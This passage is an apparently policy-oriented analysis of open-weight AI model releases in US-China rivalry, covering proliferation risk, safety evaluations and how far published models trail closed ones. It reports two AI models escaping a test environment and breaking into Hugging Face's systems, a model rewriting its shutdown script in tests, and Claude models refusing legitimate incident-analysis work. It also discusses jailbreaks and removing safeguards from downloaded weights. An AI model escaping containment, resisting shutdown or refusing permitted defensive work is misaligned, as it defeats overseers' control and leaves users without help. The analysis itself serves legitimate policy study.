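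A developer could achieve much of this by giving Huawei the weights privately. Publishing saves it from making a separate deal with each chipmaker, and it creates foreign users who might one day buy Chinese chips. But the chipmakers benefit more clearly than the developer does, so this probably explains why Beijing tolerates open releases better than it explains why a startup makes them.

A Chinese government would welcome more customers, free engineering help and better domestic chips whether it wanted to dominate the world or only to catch up. The commercial explanation for publishing weights is therefore compatible with almost any view of Beijing's aims.

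### Influence through standards and dependence

Soft power is the ability to get what one wants by attracting others rather than by forcing or paying them. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND paper, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) compare the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans and find that both call for open models. They argue that such models are becoming an important part of each country's soft power, and that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology and infrastructure. They advise Washington to give more support to American open models, adjust export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. They want the United States to publish more in order to compete with China, so open releases can be part of a rivalry.

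Daniels had earlier said, in *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues, 2025), that China seemed intent on getting its technology into the AI systems of developing countries, where polls find more optimism about AI than in rich ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese models appeal to many countries partly because they are cheaper than closed American ones and countries can adapt them to their own languages.

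Zhang Huibin, one of the legal scholars whose case for holding the weights appeared earlier, is unusually open about what the publisher stands to gain. In the June 2026 article that Cheung and Wang cite, he argues that countries that adopt strong open models will also "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Zhang is an academic writing in a university journal, so the phrase is evidence of how some Chinese experts see open weights rather than a statement of government policy.

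The dependence would come mostly from the services around a model. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A ministry that started with that service would build its software around Huawei's tools and train its staff to use them, and after a few years it might find switching providers very expensive. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think this may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers from Southeast Asia. Luong warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the ability to set technical standards.

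So far, the evidence that Chinese models are popular is much stronger than the evidence that users are locked in to them. Kotasthane and colleagues count more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen, but they say lock-in would require high costs for rewriting code, retraining models and moving to new servers, and that this condition is not yet met. In another RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) find that China's AI diplomacy reaches more countries than America's, and does so earlier and more often. But they doubt that it has much influence on everyday users, who probably account for most of the use they measured.

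Adopting Chinese technology may also do less to spread Chinese rules than Zhang suggests. According to Luong, DeepSeek helped to popularise step-by-step reasoning and a design that activates only the relevant parts of a large model for each piece of text, both of which are now standard in leading models everywhere. American laboratories could use both techniques without accepting any Chinese view of how governments should regulate AI. Zhang's argument is more plausible for a country that buys the model, the servers and the technical support together.

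*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the Chinese Communist Party treats China's advanced AI systems, including open-weight ones, as instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. Even economic dominance, though, falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

To gain influence through its models, China also needs foreigners to have good ones, at least at first, which conflicts with seeking a monopoly. A rival that believes China releases models to gain influence therefore has some reason to expect the releases to continue for a while.

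Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin restricting releases gradually, probably from late 2028, once three things have happened: its hundreds of developers have shrunk to perhaps five to eight large companies that Beijing can coordinate, foreign customers have come to rely on Chinese cloud services, and releasing more free models no longer lowers American prices much. China might then delay releasing weights by six months, require licences for the largest models abroad, or give members of WAICO better access than others.

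The paper compares AI with solar panels. China dominated the solar panel market but never restricted exports, because its manufacturers made their money from worldwide sales. An AI supplier may gain more leverage over its users, since they need updates and support, while an installed panel keeps working if the supplier stops selling. But if the supplier restricts access too early, users will leave. The paper estimates that China would have real bargaining power if other developers took 12 to 18 months to match the restricted models, and very little if they took only a few months. These are informed guesses about a fast-moving industry, so the exact lengths of time should not be given much weight.

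### When publishing stops paying

If companies publish weights for commercial reasons, we would expect them to stop when another strategy becomes more profitable. Meta is a useful test because it faced no American export controls on its chips and did not answer to Chinese officials. In his 2024 letter in favour of open source, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because, unlike its closed competitors, its business did not depend on selling access to AI.

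His position had shifted by July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported a new letter in which he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He cited safety, but Meta's business had also changed. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics had accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark tests. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its cofounder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

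In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta let only selected partners connect their software to the model, which made it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Less than two years earlier, Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a positive AI future. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

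Meta released the weights of its small Muse Glimmer model in August. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted lower US barriers to open models so that American ones could compete better with Chinese ones. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported that he also promised to publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 and to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases.

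On October 15, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open-weight model to date (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta also said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

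Profit could explain why Meta released the weights of Llama and Muse Spark Open but not those of Muse Spark. But it could explain almost any decision Meta made, so the record may be weak evidence for the commercial account. Safety may have mattered too, as Zuckerberg said. The record is better evidence that years of open releases and public advocacy did not commit Meta to publishing its next model.

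Yang's remark of March 2024 was a more specific prediction, that leaders will keep their models closed and laggards will publish theirs. It fits the leading American companies fairly well. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. Four months later, the Stanford researchers found 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from unnamed models. OpenAI had given away a model unlikely to take many customers from its paid ones.

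Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1, 2026. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported that Amazon was pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Amazon is the world's largest seller of cloud computing, so it can profit when customers rent its servers to run a free model, much as Alibaba does.

Alibaba has been less consistent. It published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its service. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that engineers wanted to release all the weights, while managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang say this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May, but in July it decided to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, a model almost as large as Kimi K3.

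Technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suggested that Xi's speech that month in favour of open source may have influenced the decision. If so, politics outweighed the managers' commercial judgment. But Moonshot had unveiled K3 and promised to release its weights only days before, so Alibaba may instead have wanted to keep up with a competitor.

ByteDance fits the prediction fairly well. It has more chips than the startups and can reach the public through its own very popular apps, so it has less need to publish Doubao's weights to get noticed.

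Yang's own company is a difficult case for his prediction, because his earlier reasoning implies that Moonshot should have kept the weights of a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro private. When the model appeared on Moonshot's service in October 2026, Moonshot's benchmarks put it about level with two of the best American models, and the company promised to release the weights within two weeks. By December anyone could download them.

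Li's account of Zhipu suggests why it did not. A better model does not make American companies any more willing to send their data to a Chinese server. A developer's choice seems to depend on whether it could sell closed access to the customers it wants, not simply on how good its model is. OpenAI can do so almost everywhere outside China, and ByteDance can at home. Moonshot and Zhipu still have trouble abroad, so they publish models that an American company of the same standing would sell.

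These companies are still keeping a little more for themselves. Kimi K2's licence required only that very large commercial users display its name, whereas K3's requires many hosting companies to negotiate. Zhipu gave subscribers GLM-5.2 three days before it published the weights in June. In November it gave them GLM-5.4 and set no date for the weights, saying it first had to finish making the model safer. Outsiders can't tell whether such a delay is for safety or to sell subscriptions, at least until the weights appear.

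### Capability without goodwill

Defenders of open weights can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a self-interested release gives the rival a better model. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help it investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack as carrying one out. Hugging Face, an American company, then turned to a compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 to win customers and attention.

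Poorer countries benefit in the same way. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Indian companies are switching to Chinese models to control costs, and that one investor has seen startups cut theirs by roughly a factor of ten.

However, self-interest also limits what the rival gets. A company that publishes for profit has a reason to hold back whatever would earn more in private, and it can withhold individual parts of a system. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that a developer could publish weights that reason well but reserve tool use and image understanding for its own service. Foreigners would then have a good model without the features that make it most useful.

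A rival may even find a profitable release easier to rely on than one made out of goodwill. It can study Moonshot's sales and licences to make a reasonable guess about whether the company will publish again next year, but it has no comparable way to measure goodwill. But that guess would not apply to a model that could give a state a decisive advantage.

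## The case that the cost in proliferation is too high

Critics argue that a government can be wrong to let its companies publish strong models even if it sincerely wants to calm a rival. The rival gets the models, but so do criminals, terrorists and governments that neither country would choose to help. This argument doesn't depend on whether the publisher was generous or self-interested, because the capability spreads just as far either way.

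People who make this case can also accept that most uses of open weights are harmless or helpful. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, depends on open weights for some of its safety research. It has called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", but has also warned that they can spread harmful capabilities quickly and irreversibly.

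### More recipients than the rival

Suppose a published model is good at finding flaws in software. The rival's military could use it to attack the publisher's power grid, and a gang could use it to extort money from hospitals in both countries. Military use hurts only the publisher and benefits the rival, whereas crime and terrorism hurt both.

This difference matters for reassurance because helping a rival's military is more painful for a state that wants to dominate that rival than for one content with parity. Accepting that loss can therefore reveal something about the publisher's aims. Accepting a higher risk of crime or terrorism reveals much less, since it hurts the publisher about equally whatever its aims. A benign government may even have more reason than a hostile one to keep the weights private, because it would care about foreign victims and the hostile one would not.

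A state that only wanted to reassure one rival could, in principle, do so without releasing the model to the whole world. It could give the rival the weights privately, or let the rival's experts test the model on a guarded computer. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to offer this for its best models, but criminals would get nothing from such an arrangement unless the weights leaked.

An open-weight release is a believable sign of sharing because it is permanent, but this also means that mistakes cannot be corrected. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that after release, the developer cannot repair a safeguard that fails or withdraw the model. Tests before release measure what people can get out of a model at that time. If someone finds a way to get much more out of it a year later, every copy becomes more dangerous.

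Licences offer little protection. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models although the licence forbade it. The think tank also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

### Hacking with published models

In a July 2026 report, UK AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American ones on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest required a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest typically required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

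The institute also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves on The Last Ones, its simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers can download something similar and run it without safeguards. The newsletter Import AI (2026), written by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, contrasts the controllable frontier with "the lawless openly diffused frontier" catching up behind it. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has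 an interest in the matter, but the measurements come from the British government.

Published models can also make attacks cheap. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro did not get as far into the network. UK AISI did not buy access to the Chinese models from their developers, so its real costs may have differed. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the testing.

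Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it, so a well-run bank would be a much harder target.

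K3 did worse on a test that used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model had to turn these flaws into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the most capable models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average and K3 achieved in none.

A government with access to the best American models would gain little from K3. But a criminal might get more practical help from K3 than from those stronger models, because ordinary customers can't switch off the American models' outer safeguards, as the testers did. Moonshot has since published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the July scores probably understate what people can now download. In October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Kimi was curbing help with offensive hacking. Such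 curbs may stop casual users, but people who have the weights can often undo them.

### Biology

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a harm that publisher and rival would share, since an epidemic started in one country could spread to the other. UK AISI reported in late 2025 that the leading models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and by up to 90 percent at helping someone work out why a laboratory experiment had failed. These figures describe the best models, whether open or closed. The 2026 tests of published models mostly measure only how often a model refuses dangerous questions.

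*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes one such test. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone. Another 149 concern research that verified scientists may need but the general public doesn't, and 144 are harmless, though some come close to risky topics. SecureBio put the questions to 52 models from ten developers. The strictest model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, so developers can apparently make a model much safer without making it much less useful to biologists.

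While SecureBio was writing up its results, Google added a layer of refusals to the service through which customers reach Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 percent, with no loss on the harmless ones. If Google had published Gemini's weights, it could have improved its own service in the same way, but it could not have changed the copies people already had.

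The American centre ran a smaller test on GLM-5.2, using weights downloaded from Hugging Face. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building working exploits.

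CAISI's biology test scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. SecureBio also measured refusals and says it still has to add scores for the quality of the answers. Their results show that published models will discuss dangerous biology fairly freely, but not how much that would help someone make a weapon.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

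Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control in the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. It also measures the effect of guardrails, the outer protections in a developer's own service. DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia agreed its fee in advance and says that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings.

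Without guardrails, V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often. In tests where the model could interfere with its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. When testers attacked the model's safeguards and adapted their methods as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

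The shutdown figures need some caution because the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. The general result is still bad news for publishers, because V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but people who download it get no guardrails unless they add their own.

Publishers can also cite the same evaluation in their defence. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models in all five areas, so a criminal denied V4 Pro could have downloaded a more capable model from another publisher. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not complete an attack on a live target on its own.

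### Documented misuse

Laboratory tests measure what models could do for an attacker, not what attackers have done with them. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was no evidence of safety while the models were improving so fast. Misuse may also be hard to trace, because the developer has no logs from a model someone else runs on private hardware.

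The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates the critics' argument. OpenAI's own investigation found that the break-in was mainly due to an unreleased research model, which the company had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face investigated with the help of a published model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines so that it could analyse more than 17,000 recorded events without sending sensitive evidence to outside providers. But one incident can't establish how often a published model is this useful, and nobody has measured how much longer the investigation would have taken without it.

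### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that keeping weights private, as with closed models, delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and builds a mathematical model of this. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, train its own model on a closed model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a similar foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can't do any of these things. Keeping weights private may therefore hold back defenders for longer than the attackers it is meant to delay.

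In the model, members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. After *t* years, a share e^(−λ*t*) of the group still lacks one, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders still lack a substitute.

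If the laboratory publishes the weights on the first day, everyone gets the model at once. A group's gain one year ahead is the share of its members who would otherwise still be waiting, multiplied by how useful the model is to them. If the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain 0.50 and sophisticated adversaries 0.39. In the baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), so the gains are roughly 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries.

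So defenders gain a little more, but that alone does not justify publishing. The calculation leaves out opportunists, people with few skills or resources who would misuse a model if it were free and easy to get. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so a release gives them nearly all of it. A given improvement in attack may also cause more damage than the same improvement in defence prevents, in which case a release could leave everyone worse off even though defenders gained more. Finally, Commey subtracts a one-time penalty for public releases because nobody can recall them.

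Different inputs can also change which side gains more from a release. At the baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries gain more than defenders after one year if the model is more than about 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders. Adversaries also gain more if defenders, rather than they, find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's examples, with a substitution rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'.

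Commey then ranks four policies by their overall effect on welfare, counting wider benefits such as privacy and competition as well as security. Commey repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs to test how much the ranking depends on the assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline welfare (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it ranks first | Where it tends to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
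| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% | Misuse is fairly high, but wide access still helps defence |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Misuse is moderate and adversaries find substitutes quickly |
| Closed access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Misuse is severe and adversaries find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Misuse is very low |

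Closed access ranks first far more often when opportunistic misuse is high, in 38.2 percent of combinations from the highest quarter of the misuse range compared with 2.5 percent from the lowest. Its share of first places falls from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as adversaries find substitutes faster, and from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the wider benefits of openness grow. The share for open weights with safeguards rises from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as more independent defenders add to one another's protection.

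These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. With wider input ranges, closed access ranks first 32.3 percent of the time and safeguarded open weights 33.4 percent. The percentages therefore reflect Commey's assumptions, not the odds that a given policy is right. The model is more useful as a list of what someone would have to measure before claiming that a release was safe or that withholding gained time.

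Commey also considers a rival state that already has an adequate substitute, and finds that withholding no longer limits what that state can do. Publishing then gives the rival no military gain either, so a release offers little reassurance, because it does nothing to narrow the gap and the publisher gives up too little to reveal much about its aims. If the rival has no substitute, publishing does narrow the gap. Opportunists gain almost the full capability in both cases. For the United States, Chinese releases look much more like the case where the rival already has a substitute.

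Those who believe releases reassure rivals could fairly object that Commey's model has no explicit term for a lower risk of war. If a release made preventive action even slightly less likely, that benefit might outweigh a good deal of crime. But the objection depends on evidence that releases make rivals less fearful, which a model of misuse can't provide.

### Marginal risk and wider defence

Supporters of open weights often accuse critics of comparing a release with a world in which the dangerous capability doesn't exist. Kapoor and colleagues, whose 2024 work on open models Commey builds on, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with its substitutes. For a biology question, the substitutes might include textbooks, search engines and the models already on Hugging Face. On this measure V4 Pro probably added little,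 since Concordia found that better open-weight models already existed in every area it tested.

A determined attacker may also get some dangerous help from a closed model, but the attack takes work and the company can respond. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, for every system it tested. The institute also found that jailbreaking had become harder over time and that the strength of the defences depended mostly on how much effort the company had made.

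Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. On the British network test, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, so K3's publisher could say it had added only six steps. The next publisher can then compare its model with K3. Each company may truthfully claim to have added little, even though together they have added a lot. A government that could restrain all its developers should compare their releases with what would be available if none of them had published, including foreign models.

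SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models give little practical security if permissive open-weight models of similar ability appear a few months later. A supporter of open weights could cite the same fact as a reason to stop restricting closed models. Which conclusion is better depends on whether the leading publishers of open-weight models could still agree to limit releases, and on how much worse the next generation of models would make the problem.

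The other reply is that publication strengthens defence. Independent maintainers work on different programs, in different languages and countries, and a central team could hardly cover them all. Public weights let all of these maintainers use the model on their own code. But a repair protects nobody until someone has tested and installed it, and an attacker may need only one machine that its owner forgot to update. The July tests measured attacks, and nobody has yet published comparable figures for how many repairs open-weight models have produced and how quickly users installed them, so the size of the defensive benefit is largely guesswork.

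Some supporters of open release also question the critics' motives. In a CSET collection of older quotations, the AI researcher Andrew Ng complains that lobbyists for large companies exaggerate the danger because some of those companies would rather not compete with open source. Commey accepts that a company earning money from closed access may favour more restriction than is good for society. But a publisher of open weights may favour too little restriction, because it gets the customers and publicity while strangers suffer the harm from misuse. If Chinese companies release models mainly for commercial reasons, they have no obvious reason to take full account of harm abroad, such as a ransom paid by a hospital.

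Not everyone who needs a model for defence needs it to be public. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and national response teams could keep an approved model on their own machines, whether or not its weights were public. Another option is an emergency mode in which a closed provider lets identified responders analyse live attacks and later reviews what they did. Either might have worked for Hugging Face in July if someone had set it up before the attack.

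### Releasing in tiers

Researchers have proposed making access to a model depend on how dangerous it is, rather than publishing everything or nothing. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, would have developers publish a model's weights only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively reduce its risks. More dangerous models would stay under restricted access, even if the company had released earlier models openly. The policy would also need public institutions that can detect and respond to misuse, which the think tank considers as important as technical safeguards.

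UK AISI likewise suggests combining measures during training with safeguards, audits and access controls. It says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Commey's defender-first policy uses time as the tier. Chosen defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets it later. The delay achieves something only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender succeeds in time is:

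μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a six-month window gives about a 60 percent chance and a one-year window about 70 percent. No window, however long, gives more than about 72 percent, because some adversaries find substitutes first. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a full year gives only 11 percent. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested repairs, instead of choosing a date in advance.

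Developers are already trying versions of this. Concordia AI noted a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026, and Cheung and Wang think Beijing may adopt tiered rules of its own.

The main weakness of tiered release is that developers don't share a standard. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2025 that one company could publish, with very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a careful developer waits a year but a less careful one publishes an equally capable model after two months, the longer wait doesn't help defenders. Tiered release works much better if the leading American and Chinese developers all adopt it, but rivals who fear domination may find such an agreement especially hard to reach.

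Choosing the first recipients could itself alarm a rival. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos was available only to selected American organizations. American officials might see this as a head start for defenders, but Chinese officials would notice that their country's banks and hospitals were excluded. Including them would be more reassuring and would protect more people from criminals. But a Chinese bank could hand its copy to the state, and a model that finds flaws for a bank to repair can also find flaws for an army to attack. The developer could instead keep the weights and offer the bank a monitored service, but then the bank would be protected only as long as Washington allowed it.

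## How far published models trail the strongest ones

A state could publish good models and still be hoarding if it kept better ones closed or withheld them altogether. It could also keep an advantage through compute, because a country that can run more copies of the same model gets more use from it. Outsiders can measure the lead of closed models fairly well and can roughly estimate compute, but they know about withheld models mostly because developers have chosen to mention them.

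### The lag behind the best public models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by counting how many days before its weights came out the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over several years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

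The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first five months of 2026. It found a longer lag in hacking. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model at hacking in October was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good at hacking as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

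The British and American testing institutes both examined GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 most resembled two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking. The lags below run from those models' release dates to June 2026, when GLM-5.2 came out. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pooled about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public.

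| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best of early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
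| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | A long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Various | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Various | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they stop counting on different dates. A lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, but Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights some weeks earlier. The weights were not yet out on August 14, when Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the model's launch, but they were out by September 17, when CAISI assessed it as an open-weight model. The closed models that Epoch scores just above GLM-5.3 date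 from April. If we count to the release date, as Raschka does, GLM-5.3 lagged by about four or five months, which is much closer to the government figures for GLM-5.2.

The choice of test matters more. Developers know what the questions on a public benchmark look like and can tune a model to them, deliberately or not. The LessWrong comparison found roughly twice the lag on private benchmarks, so public ones may understate how far open-weight models trail. A small experiment at Epoch is consistent with this. Its staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own work, such as analysing data and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks and that open-weight models struggled even with those. Each model attempted each task only once, so the experiment is suggestive at most.

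CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than in general capability, so open-weight models are not always further behind in hacking. Within hacking, the British institute measured a longer lag on its simulated networks than on its short tasks. It gives the networks less weight because it has few of them, and it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

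Any single measure of the gap is also imprecise. Epoch's general index gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range runs from slightly worse than GPT-5, which was then eight months old, to slightly better than GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Artificial Analysis's indexes also differ from each other. The one Raschka cites puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the firm's main index put K3.1 Pro ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

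Estimates of past lags also differ. Raschka gives Meta's Llama 3.1 a lag of 71 days in July 2024, which is the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that averaged a different set of benchmarks, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The estimates also show no clear trend. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the British institute's estimate for hacking fell.

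Open-weight models trail the best closed model in the world by roughly three to seven months, and by perhaps ten on tests that developers cannot prepare for. Because that closed model is usually American, the lag for the United States shows roughly how much better its closed models are than the ones its companies publish, while the lag for China mostly shows the distance to a foreign competitor.

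China's closed models do not seem far ahead of its published ones. In April 2026, Alibaba previewed the closed model Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day that Moonshot published K2.6. Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index and K2.6 scored 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, whose weights are still unpublished, might be an exception.

### What a few months are worth

A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, track the time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks it has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If an open-weight model follows the same path *L* months late, the leading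 model's time horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(*L* / 3.6)

A three-month lag shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.8, and a six-month lag by about 3.2. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. By this calculation, a model three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours, one six months behind about 8.5 hours, and one ten months behind, the longest lag in the table, about four hours.

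The conversion assumes that open-weight models improve at the same rate as closed ones. It also assumes that a lag on a general index or a hacking test carries over to long software tasks, which nobody has shown. The doubling time is uncertain too, and if it were five months, the factors would be about 1.5 and 2.3. A time horizon three times as long does not make a model three times as powerful, because someone with the weaker model can often split a long job into shorter ones and check each result before going on.

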